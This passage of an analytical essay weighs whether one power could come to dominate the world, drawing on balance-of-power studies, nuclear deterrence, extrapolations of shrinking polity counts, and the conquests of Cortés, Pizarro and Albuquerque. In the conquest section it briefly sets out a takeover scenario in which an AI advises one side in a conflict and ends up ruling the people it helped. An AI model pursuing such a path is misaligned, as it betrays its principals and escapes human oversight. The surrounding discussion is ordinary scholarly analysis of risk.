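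Two systems are too few to show which outcome is more common. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked for an answer outside modern Europe. The companion book by Kaufman and colleagues presents the evidence in eight case studies, which range from the Assyrian empire of 900 BC to East Asia in 1900 and include ancient India, Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, and the Americas before and after Columbus. The outcome was repeatedly hegemony rather than balance. Since this contradicted the main prediction of balance-of-power theory, the researchers also checked whether states had at least tried to balance. They argue that the evidence contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power.

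Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and came to a similar conclusion. He found strong reasons to reject the idea that power naturally tends towards balance, though a weaker version might be defensible.

These findings remove one reason for confidence that power will stay divided, but they don't show that a singleton is likely. The researchers chose the eight cases to test a theory built on European history, so the cases aren't a random sample. Hegemony is a much weaker condition than a singleton. Kaufman and colleagues define it as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and classify a system as mainly hierarchical if one power dominates most of it. Rome meets this standard, although it never subdued Parthia or many of the German tribes.

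Rome had neighbours it never conquered, and expanding empires in general kept running into new opponents. Tribes on their borders often formed states in response. Russia and later the United States entered the European system from its edges and helped restore the balance there. Today's system, by contrast, already covers the Earth, so if one country came to dominate it, no new power could arrive from outside unless independent settlements in space had grown strong enough to intervene.

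### What nuclear weapons change

None of the defeated Chinese states could destroy Qin's cities while losing a war. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to do this to an attacker without any allies, so it avoids much of the trouble with balancing alliances. It can deter an attacker even if it couldn't win the war, as long as victory would bring the attacker more damage than it is willing to accept.

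Wealth matters much less when a poorer country can do severe damage to a richer one. Assadi, crediting the researcher Ben Garfinkel, gives the example of North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's. Its political influence is much more than a twentieth of South Korea's because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. By the same reasoning, countries with 5 percent of world output might have considerable leverage over a bloc with the other 95 percent.

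Nuclear deterrence is a serious objection to the idea that a country could come to rule the world through economic growth alone. A country that produced 99 percent of world output but couldn't disarm a small nuclear state couldn't safely dictate that state's laws or taxes. There would be no singleton, despite the extreme inequality.

Deterrence works best when a state is defending its own territory. A threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's claim to an asteroid would be hard to believe, because carrying it out would almost certainly bring destruction in return. A small nuclear power might therefore keep its independence on Earth but lose any say over resources in space. This would be the kind of defeat Bostrom describes, in which a power loses without shrinking. It limits how much protection a strong defensive advantage, which is Assadi's condition, can offer.

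### Threatening the project itself

Rivals might also use threats to stop a country from getting so far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to bombing data centres. A government that expected such sabotage would have a reason not to make the bid.

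In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. To stop a rival's AI project, a state would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it might be too late. It would need to find out about the project, be able to reach it, and have enough time to decide. Christiano's slow takeoff would give governments more time than a takeoff lasting weeks, but it might not give them a clear moment to act. Each new model would be only somewhat better than the last, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres over a modest improvement would risk a war. Qin's rivals faced a similar difficulty when it took their land a piece at a time.

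### New weapons and defences

Technology could weaken either kind of deterrence. Assadi's simplest example is a reliable way to block nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power had it, that power might be able to conquer the world without first becoming much richer. If every country had it, nuclear weapons would stop protecting weak countries, and the country with the best conventional forces might win. Whether a defensive invention makes conquest harder or easier therefore depends partly on what it defends against.

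The shield would have to be extremely good. Suppose a country can launch 100 warheads, and a defence has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is still about 63 percent. At 99.9 percent it falls to about 10 percent, which many governments would still consider too high when the loss could be a major city. If AI could track submarines and mobile launchers, an attacker might do better to destroy most of the weapons before launch and use the shield only against the rest. The attacker would also have to trust a system never tested in a real nuclear war.

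Other inventions could also protect weaker countries. If drones or mines made invasion much harder, a country would need a larger lead to conquer its neighbours, even if no country had nuclear weapons. Assadi argues that the more technology favours defence, the more suddenly one country would have to outgrow the others to overwhelm them. But better protection for data centres could have the opposite effect. If a leading country could hide its AI project underground and secure its software against intrusion, its rivals could no longer stop the project early. They would then have to rely on deterring whatever it produced.

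## Whether history shows a trend toward a single state

Qin conquered all its rivals, but only within China, and no empire since has held more than about a quarter of the world's land. But Bostrom's argument from the growth of political units doesn't depend on any one conqueror. If polities have been getting larger and fewer for thousands of years, the process might end in a single state even if many empires fail along the way. Several researchers have measured and extrapolated this trend, and their dates for a single world state range from 2200 to 5300.

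### Counting polities

The simplest measure is the number of independent polities. Carneiro estimated in his 2005 lecture that this number peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC, when most polities were single villages. Villages kept growing and splitting after that, but larger polities absorbed them faster than new ones appeared. He counted 193 polities in 2005.

The number halved a little more than eleven times in about 3,500 years, falling from half a million to 193. If the rate was constant, each halving took about 310 years. At that rate, the number would reach one in about 4350, after between seven and eight more halvings.

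Carneiro had once projected a much earlier date. In 1978 he calculated that the number of polities would reach one around 2300, according to *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (Taagepera, 1997). His figures were different then, with a peak of 600,000 polities around 1000 BC, but a constant rate of decline would bring the date forward only to about 3970, so a date of 2300 requires the decline to speed up. Carneiro did think it had been speeding up. He wrote in 1970 that once villages began to combine, the process continued "at a progressively faster pace". But to fall from 193 in 2005 to one in 2300, the number of states would have to halve about every 39 years, and it has risen since 1978.

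The constant-rate date is also sensitive to the number of states assumed at each end of the series. Nobody knows how many villages were independent in 1500 BC, and if there were 50,000 polities instead of half a million, the date moves from 4350 to about 5300. The lower figure is plausible, since *More People and Yet Fewer States*, the opening chapter of a 2024 book on the subject, puts the number of tribes and states 5,000 years ago in the tens of thousands. At the other end, the world had roughly 70 independent states in 1945, and someone who made Carneiro's calculation then would have got a date of about 3600, some 750 years earlier than the same calculation gave sixty years later.

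### Weighting states by size

A simple count treats Tuvalu and India as equals. The Estonian political scientist Rein Taagepera avoids this by using the effective number of states, a measure he helped to develop for counting political parties. To calculate it, square each state's share of the world's land, add the squares together, and divide one by the result:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

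Suppose four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.333, so the effective number of states is 3.0, and land is about as concentrated as it would be among three equal states. If the smallest state broke into five equal pieces, the number of states would double from four to eight, but the effective number would rise only to 3.02. If the largest state broke in half instead, the effective number would rise to 4.3.

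This helps with ancient history, because researchers can ignore thousands of small polities without much error. Taagepera measured the areas of states in historical atlases and compared them with all the land outside Antarctica, 133 million square kilometres. Where the atlases show no state, he assumed that small groups controlled the land. He also treated the whole world as one political system from the start, although the Americas had no dealings with Eurasia for most of the period.

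| Date | Effective number of polities, by area |
|---|---|
| Before about 3200 BC | perhaps 1 million |
| At imperial peaks before 650 BC | 8,000 or more |
| About 500 BC, under the Persian empire | about 600 |
| About 1300, under the Mongols | about 30 |
| 1925, at the height of the British Empire | 9 |
| 1990 | 19 |
| 1995, after the Soviet Union broke up | 24 |

Most of these figures are low points. Between the Persian and Mongol empires, the number rose back to nearly 1,000 whenever large empires collapsed. Since 1800 it has stayed below 30.

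Taagepera fitted a curve to the whole series, assuming that the effective number falls by the same percentage each year. This was the simplest assumption, and he had no theoretical reason to expect the rate to change. The curve is *N* = 1300*e*^(−0.0019*t*), where *N* is the effective number and *t* is the year AD. It halves about every 365 years and reaches one around 3800. The actual figures have always stayed within a factor of ten of the curve, but that is a very wide band. If they stay within it, the number could reach one as early as 2600 or remain above one until about 5000.

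### Land and people

He then repeated the calculation with population. Large states tend to form where people already live, so they usually hold a larger share of the world's people than of its land. The effective number by population is therefore lower, and was 15 in 1995.

Taagepera also proposed a rule that connects the two measures. The population number can't be below one, and it shouldn't be above the area number, because states don't prefer empty land to inhabited land. Lacking other information, he guessed that it would lie at the geometric mean of these limits, which is the square root of the area number. If the area number is 100, the population number should be about 10. Under this rule, both numbers reach one together, as they must, because a state that holds all the land also holds everyone living on it.

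The long-run averages fit this rule fairly well, but the present doesn't. For 1995, the rule gives a population number of about 5, the square root of 24, but the actual number was three times that. Taagepera attributes the gap to population growing fastest outside the old river valleys where the first great states formed. States have also taken formal control of nearly empty regions such as northern Siberia, which makes land look more concentrated.

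The population curve reaches one around 4300, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the area curve. The effective number by population fell from about a thousand in 3000 BC to about 5 in AD 100, when Han China and Rome together ruled a large part of humanity. Since then it has moved up and down with no clear trend. It was back at about 5 after 1800 and then tripled during the twentieth century. The fitted curve still slopes downwards because of the fall before AD 100, but the data since then give no reason on their own to predict a single state.

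China accounts for much of this pattern. Its present territory held 37 percent of the world's people in 1800 and 21 percent in 1995, the lowest share in at least 1,300 years. China was already a giant state two thousand years ago, and other countries' populations have since grown faster.

### The 2024 projections

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People, Fewer States*, extend the data back to 3500 BC and forward to 2025. They divide the period into the ages of Runner, Rider and Engineer empires, according to how fast rulers could send messages. They also measure concentration by the largest state's share of the world's land or people.

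Another square root rule, according to the chapter *How Top States Have Become Larger*, is that the most populous state's share of the world's people tends to be the square root of its share of the land. China under the Qing dynasty held about 11 percent of the land around 1800, so by this rule it should have had about 33 percent of the people, close to the actual 37 percent. The rule doesn't apply to states that are the largest by area but not by population, such as Russia.

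With two measures, each applied to land and to people, Taagepera and Nemčok get four dates for a single world state.

| Measure | By land area | By population |
|---|---|---|
| Share held by the largest state | about 4400 | about 5300 |
| Effective number of states | about 3700 | about 5000 |

*How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, the chapter that gives the lower pair of dates, combines all four dates into an estimate of the year 4600. Taagepera and Nemčok warn that "projections are not predictions" and describe the immediate future as wide open, because a hundred years have often been enough to change the number and size of states completely. They also caution that environmental damage could interrupt the trend first.

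All four dates should be the same, because a state that held all the land would also hold all the people, its share would be 100 percent and the effective number would be one. The dates differ by 1,600 years, so at least three of them must be wrong by centuries even if the trends continue. Taagepera's equivalent estimate in 1997 was about the year 4000, and 27 years of further work and new data have moved the combined date 600 years later.

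### Growth in steps

Polities also grew less steadily than a smooth curve suggests. In *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and colleagues track the area of the largest state in what they call the Central System, the network of warring and allied states that began in Mesopotamia and Egypt and eventually took in the whole world. They mostly find cycles, in which the largest state grows to about the size of earlier leaders and then declines. Occasionally a state grows to about twice the old limit. The researchers call this an upsweep if later states also reach the new size, and a surge if the old limits return.

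They find five upsweeps in about 4,500 years, starting with the Akkadian empire in Mesopotamia. After it fell, about a thousand years passed before another state, Egypt, matched its size. The next upsweep began with the Assyrians and continued under the Persians. The last three were those of the Islamic caliphates, the Mongols and the modern colonial empires. The Mongol case is doubtful by their own definition, because the conquest was brief and much smaller states followed it. The modern upsweep has only partly lasted. Russia, the largest state today, has about half the area that Britain ruled in 1925, though it is larger than any empire before 1600 except the Mongols'.

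The states that caused upsweeps often came from the edge of an older centre of power, as the Persians and the first caliphs did. So even someone who correctly expected an upsweep would have struggled to predict which state would cause it.

Taagepera found the clearest jump in the size of the largest state between 650 and 500 BC. Before then, no state covered more than 1.1 million square kilometres. Persia then reached 5.5 million, and the world's largest state has never been smaller than 2.3 million since. He attributes the change to better methods of governing from a distance. Persian kings used relay stations to speed up messages, and Chinese emperors later divided control of each province among three officials who kept watch on one another. A second jump between 1600 and 1800 is less certain. The compass and then the telegraph helped to hold together empires on several continents, but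 the record sizes of these empires were not clearly above the earlier trend.

If growth comes in steps, the average rate over 5,000 years doesn't describe any particular century. A forecaster would need to know when the next step was coming, which can't be read from the curve.

### Measuring complexity instead

Other researchers have measured how societies were organised rather than how large they were. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used a catalogue of 289 archaeological traditions (roughly, past cultures known from their remains). They found that political integration had risen at an increasing rate over 12,000 years, following a quadratic curve. They extended the curve and concluded that a world state would probably appear by AD 5000.

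This result comes from different data, so it provides some independent support for a long trend, but less for the date. None of the 289 traditions had a world state, so estimating the date requires extending the curve beyond the data. Peregrine and colleagues acknowledge potential problems with their method and the theory behind it, but consider the extrapolation reasonable.

Seshat, a databank of features of past societies around the world, allows more detailed comparisons. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, reports that work with Seshat has reduced many social indicators to a single dimension of complexity. A researcher who knows how a society scores on some indicators can therefore guess the rest fairly easily. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), large groups,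 cities, political hierarchy and inequality often, though not always, appear together.

*The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) sorted 271 past societies by their similarities, using an improved version of the Seshat data. The societies fell into two clearly separate types, with five smaller groups within them, whereas some other analyses present complexity as a smooth scale.

A country can become more complex, by adding ministries, courts and railways, without absorbing any of its neighbours, and all of today's states could go on doing this while remaining independent. Seshat research is therefore good evidence that societies in different parts of the world have developed in similar ways, but very little evidence that they will end up under one government.

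### Empires that broke up

The largest empires have all lost most or much of their territory, sometimes within a generation. The areas below come mainly from Taagepera's measurements.

| Empire | Peak area (million km²) | Share of the world's land | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic Caliphate | 11.1 in 750 | 8% | 1.0 by 900 |
| Mongol empire | 24 in 1309 | 18% | largest successor 11 in 1310 |
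| Spain | 13.7 in 1810 | 10% | 0.9 by 1830 |
| France | 11.5 in 1920 | 9% | 0.7 by 1962 |
| Britain | 35 in 1925 | 26% | about 0.24 today |
| Soviet Union | 22.3 in 1945 | 17% | Russia, 17.1 in 1991 |

Large polities have become bigger over time but have not lasted longer. Taagepera measured how long each stayed above half of its stable maximum size. For the 78 that had run their full course, the median was 130 years, with no tendency to rise or fall over five millennia. Only 16 lasted 300 years or more. Those that expanded slowly lasted somewhat longer, but the relationship is weak.

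The United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has had 193 since South Sudan joined in 2011. Most of the increase came from decolonisation and the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Some came from existing countries that joined late, such as Switzerland, so the growth in membership somewhat exaggerates the growth in the number of states. The recent break-ups could be a temporary reversal of a long trend toward fewer states, or the end of that trend. They don't refute it by themselves, because the data on the trend already include earlier break-ups.

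Chase-Dunn and colleagues think decolonisation has partly masked a continuing trend towards larger polities. The area measure gives this view some support. Many of the new states are small, and the effective number by area was 24 in 1995, still lower than under the Mongols. Taagepera calculated that it would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent and India lost Kashmir and the Sikh region. The United States, Brazil, Australia, Canada, Russia and China would all have to break into several pieces for the world to be as fragmented as it was in 1500. The population measure suggests the opposite trend, because the effective number by population tripled in the century when the colonial empires ended.

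### Why the trend may have stopped

The causes of past growth may also have weakened. Taagepera points out that record-breaking empires often grew by taking nominal control of land where few people lived. The Mongols acquired vast areas of steppe, and much of the British Empire was Canadian tundra and Australian desert. States have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so a future record-breaking empire would have to take territory from other states or persuade them to join. This casts doubt especially on the area curve, which has the better fit and the earlier dates.

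Conquest has also become less acceptable. In a review of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch says he would have liked a discussion of how norms changed after 1945. Before then, a state could generally expect to keep territory it won in war. Since then, states have generally upheld one another's borders, and apart from a few mergers no large state has grown substantially. He thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. Russia's annexations in Ukraine show that states still sometimes violate the norm, and eighty years is a short time compared with the 5,000 years the data cover. But the norm discourages conquest, which created most of the large states in the data.

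Powerful countries may also have less to gain from conquest than they once did. According to *The SETPOL Framework* (2017), a paper from a research group at the University of California, Riverside, ancient systems alternated between several competing states and one empire that covered most or all of the central region. In the modern system, the leading powers never took over their main rivals. The paper's explanation is that they could draw wealth from distant places through trade and finance, which cost much less than governing those places. *Global State Formation* treats the succession from Dutch to British to American leadership as part of the trend towards larger polities, but if that explanation is right, the succession isn't leading towards a single government.

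### Integration without mergers

A permanent alliance could be a singleton, so a singleton might form while there were still about two hundred countries. Measures of each country's area and population would not show this, so the institutions that states have built since 1945 need separate consideration.

The United Nations is the first international body to which nearly every country belongs. But its charter is based on the sovereign equality of its members and forbids the use of force against their territorial integrity. It has helped new states gain recognition and small ones keep their independence. In this respect, its growth has tended to preserve the number of states.

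The European Union is better evidence of integration, because its members have accepted common laws and courts, and most of them share a currency. It grew from six founding members to 28, then fell to 27 when Britain left in 2020. Britain's departure showed that a member can take back its powers peacefully, which a province of a singleton could not do. Even a complete merger would barely affect the global measures. The union covers about 3 percent of the world's land, so if it had been a single state in 1995, the effective number by area would have been about 23.5 instead of 24. A world state would require many such unions to form and then unite with one another.

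Cooperation on AI is at a much earlier stage. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on identifying the risks of advanced AI and to support research into its safety. Both the United States and China signed, but the declaration isn't binding. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities and a dialogue for governments on how to govern it, but neither can impose rules on a country.

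These initiatives suggest that many governments see AI as a shared danger. But they don't transfer any power to a common authority, and such an authority would matter only if the two countries with the most advanced AI accepted it. The institutions created since 1945 therefore provide some evidence that states increasingly make rules together, but much less evidence that they are giving up the right to refuse them.

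### What the dates can tell a forecaster

The earliest projections of a world state show how much can depend on one assumption. Taagepera reports that in 1967 the anthropologist Raoul Naroll gave a world state an even chance of forming by 2200, assuming that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and no state that large has existed since. In 1973, Marano projected a date of 3500 by extending the growth of the largest empire until it filled the world's land.

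Most of the later dates fall between 3700 and 5300, but they aren't independent, since most rely on Taagepera's measurements and assume a constant rate. Nobody has yet turned a theory of why states merge into a prediction of how fast they should do so. Taagepera calls all such extrapolations highly speculative until someone does. Without a theory, there is no way to tell whether the twentieth century was a temporary deviation from the curve or when the curve stopped applying.

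The trend is so slow that the exact date hardly matters for this century. On Taagepera's area curve, the effective number falls from about 29 in 2000 to about 24 in 2100. The actual number was already 24 in 1995, so the world could follow the curve and be no more unified in 2100 than it was in 1995. Ordinary fluctuations can be several times larger than the change the trend would produce in a century. The actual number rose from 9 to 24 in the seventy years after 1925.

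The historical record counts against the forecast that states will gradually merge into a world government within the next few generations. *How Top States Have Become Larger* calls a single world state highly unlikely much before 3000 if the past is any guide. Wendt's 2003 estimate of 100 to 200 years would require a far faster process than any in these data. He might reply that nuclear weapons and the spread of equal rights are new, so a trend that starts in the Bronze Age doesn't reflect their effects. That is a fair reply, but he would then have to justify his date by those causes and not by the long-term trend.

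The same record is much less informative about a sudden route to a singleton, because it includes at least one large jump. Between 650 and 500 BC, the effective number by area fell from at least 8,000 to about 600. A fall of the same proportion from 24 would leave about two. The comparison is only suggestive, since Persia expanded into a world where most land had no large state to defend it. Faster messages can't produce another such jump on Earth, because messages already cross the planet almost instantly. Another jump would need a different cause, such as a technology that let one government supervise and administer far more people than any government can now, or overpower states that could previously resist it.

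## Whether sudden gains in power have made one actor dominant before

On at least three occasions since 1500, states have gained the means to overpower others that could previously resist them. In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese forces seized two empires and many of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Britain industrialised before any other country, and for four years after 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons. None of these leads produced a singleton, but the reasons differed, and some of them might not apply to a lead in AI.

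### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Christiano thinks a small team would need an enormous jump in productivity to take over the world. Kokotajlo replies by citing three conquests in which the winners began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. When the emperor received him in the capital, Cortés took him hostage and began to rule through him. He then hurried back to the coast to confront a force twice the size of his own, which the Spanish governor had sent to arrest him. He defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the capital rose against the Spaniards, who fled with heavy losses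 to the city of Tlaxcala and organised a general revolt against the Aztecs. At the final assault in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. He had some forty thousand men nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro ambushed him at a meeting, gave orders through him for months, then executed him and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

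Afonso de Albuquerque set out to take the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, leaving the large states around it alone. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says that Afonso had carried out his plan by 1513. That is generous, because he failed to take Aden that year and took full control of Hormuz only in 1515. His success was still remarkable for a country as small as Portugal. The economist Angus Maddison estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* that India's economy in 1500 was almost a hundred times the size of Portugal's.

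### Experience, disease and allies

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better. Kokotajlo thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for a century. The defenders had never met such invaders and often misjudged what they would dare to do.

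Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, tried the same method in North America but conquered nothing. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and marched through what is now the south-eastern United States, taking chiefs hostage as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa, until he died in 1542. The region was divided among many chiefdoms, including Coosa, so capturing one ruler did not give him control of it. Today's world, with about two hundred governments, may likewise be harder to seize than a single empire.

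Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and measles, and people in the Americas had none. In Peru, smallpox probably killed the previous emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. By Maddison's estimates, Mexico's output fell by almost two thirds between 1500 and 1600.

Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, and that it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Afonso had no such help from disease. Kokotajlo also argued that if a force conquers a society 10,000 times its size after an epidemic has removed nine tenths of that society's strength, it has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size. But an epidemic can also disorganize a society, and one whose commanders are dead and where nobody knows whom to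 obey may have lost much more than nine tenths of its strength. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption, but he dropped the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

The conquest of Mexico is a precedent for taking power with the help of local allies. Spaniards made up only about 1 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. Most of the people who destroyed the Aztec empire were its neighbours and subjects, who had their own reasons for fighting. Kokotajlo accepts this and suggests that an AI might win by advising some people in a conflict with others, and end up ruling the people it had helped. The Spaniards did something similar when they broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

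But a small band could not have kept that control for long without a larger power behind it. More Spaniards kept arriving, and the Spanish crown soon took charge. Cortés became so rich and popular that the crown curtailed his power, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. By the middle of the 16th century, a more systematic colonial government had replaced the conquistadors, according to the World History Encyclopedia. The same sequence later occurred in India, where Robert Clive of the British East India Company won control of Bengal in 1757 after the commander of the ruler's army changed sides. In 1858, the British government took over the company's territory.

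The gap in weapons may also have been wider than Kokotajlo suggests. Steel, cavalry and pikes had been common in Europe and Asia for centuries but were new to the Americas, so perhaps any large Eurasian state that could get an army across the ocean would have won. In the Indian Ocean, local fleets could rarely beat Portuguese ships. The conquests are therefore weak evidence that a slight advantage is enough, but much better evidence that a conqueror doesn't need more resources than its victims if it can divide them.

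None of the conquerors came close to ruling the world. China drove off Portuguese fleets in 1521 and 1522, and the Dutch took Malacca, one of Afonso's main conquests, in 1641. Spain kept most of its American empire for about three centuries but never subdued France, England or the Ottomans.

### How large Britain's lead was

Britain is the usual example of a country pulling ahead through economic growth. Assadi says the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. Davidson, writing for Forethought, says the share rose eightfold. Maddison's estimates give the following shares.

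| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 22.3% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 32.9% |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 19.1% | 8.9% |

Britain's share of world output never exceeds about 9 percent in these data. It rose eightfold only if the count starts in 1500, some two and a half centuries before the industrial revolution. Between 1700 and 1870 it roughly tripled. The share exceeds 15 percent only if India is included, which brings it to 21 percent in 1870 and 16 percent in 1913. But Britain acquired India's output by conquest, and India had produced about a quarter of the world's output before British rule.

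The choice of starting date strongly affects the forecasts that Assadi and Davidson base on this case. Davidson's forecast that the United States would reach about 70 percent of world output assumes an eightfold gain. Between 1700 and 1870, Britain's output grew about 3.4 times relative to everyone else's. The same gain would take the United States to about 53 percent, barely above the half that Davidson's argument requires. Measuring Britain's gain from 1820 instead would take the United States to only 38 percent.

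Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent, but his own figures for Britain imply a smaller rise. Britain grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world in going from 1 to 15 percent. A country that began at 15 percent and did the same would end up with about 75 percent.

In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, the economic historian Stephen Broadberry writes that Maddison's data before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation". The comparison with 1500 or 1700 could therefore be far off. The evidence against a British share of 15 percent comes from the figures for 1870 and 1913, which are firmer.

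Britain's industrial lead gave it more power than its share of world output would suggest. In the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, a small British force with steam gunboats imposed a treaty on China, whose economy was still much larger. Britain had the world's strongest navy for most of the nineteenth century and built the largest empire in history. But it had a small army by European standards and never tried to conquer France, Germany or Russia. Its industrial lead lasted roughly a century.

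### How others caught up with Britain

Britain tried to keep its industrial techniques at home. Until 1824 the law forbade skilled workers to emigrate, and until 1843 it restricted exports of textile machinery. Neither rule worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed to the United States in 1789, and within a few years was running a mill in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

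Once Parliament lifted the bans on exporting machines, British companies sold them openly, and British investors helped pay for foreign railways. Each sale made somebody in Britain richer and helped a future competitor. Davidson expects American AI companies to spread their technology in much the same way.

Britain lost its economic lead even though its economy kept growing. By Maddison's figures, it grew by about 2 percent a year from 1820 to 1870 and by 1.9 percent from 1870 to 1913. In the second period, Germany grew by 2.8 percent a year and the United States by 3.9 percent. Copying British technology explains part of their faster growth. The United States also had far more land and took in millions of immigrants, so once it had similar technology, it was likely to become the larger economy.

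### The American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb was a much more sudden advance than anything in Britain's industrial revolution. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But she notes that they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, and the United States could make only a few at first.

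According to government figures released decades later, the United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. A team of about 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one of the early bombs. Until 1948 the air force had only about thirty aircraft that could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack might kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They didn't expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender, and they thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. An American president who wanted to rule the world would have had to start by fighting the Soviet Union, and these officers didn't expect atomic bombing to win that war.

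### Proposals to use the monopoly

Some people wanted the United States to act while it alone had the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built it, argued in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let any nation outside its alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the factories of any that tried. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, told the American ambassador that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if they refused.

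The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly to create something close to a singleton. He believed that only a world government with a monopoly of serious weapons could prevent nuclear war in the long run. The Soviet Union seemed unlikely to join one willingly, so he thought the United States and its allies should put great pressure on it while they alone had the bomb.

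Newspapers reported in November 1948 that Bertrand Russell had called for war in a talk at Westminster School in London. He complained that they had misrepresented him. He had proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war and expected it to give in, but he was also prepared for the threat to fail. He denied for some years that he had ever supported preventive war, then acknowledged in a 1959 BBC interview that he had thought it might be necessary to fight if the Soviet Union kept refusing international control of atomic energy.

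### The Baruch Plan

The United States had proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, in a plan that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect every country. No member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place.

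The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto. Each side was asking the other to take most of the risk. The American plan would have sent inspectors into Soviet territory while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

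In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan needed Soviet agreement to go further and never got it. This is the problem of trust that Wendt describes. Even if the plan had succeeded, the authority it proposed would have controlled only one technology, and not taxes or ordinary armies, so it would not have been a singleton.

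### Why the monopoly didn't last or lead to a singleton

American leaders had neither the means nor the wish to rule the world. The U.S. armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. The United States could destroy cities, but it couldn't have occupied the Soviet Union. President Truman showed no interest in preventive war, and most voters wanted their soldiers home.

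The Soviet Union didn't behave as if it expected an attack. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, although it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had dozens. The United States responded by flying in supplies. It used its nuclear monopoly mainly to reassure Western European countries, with which it founded NATO in April 1949.

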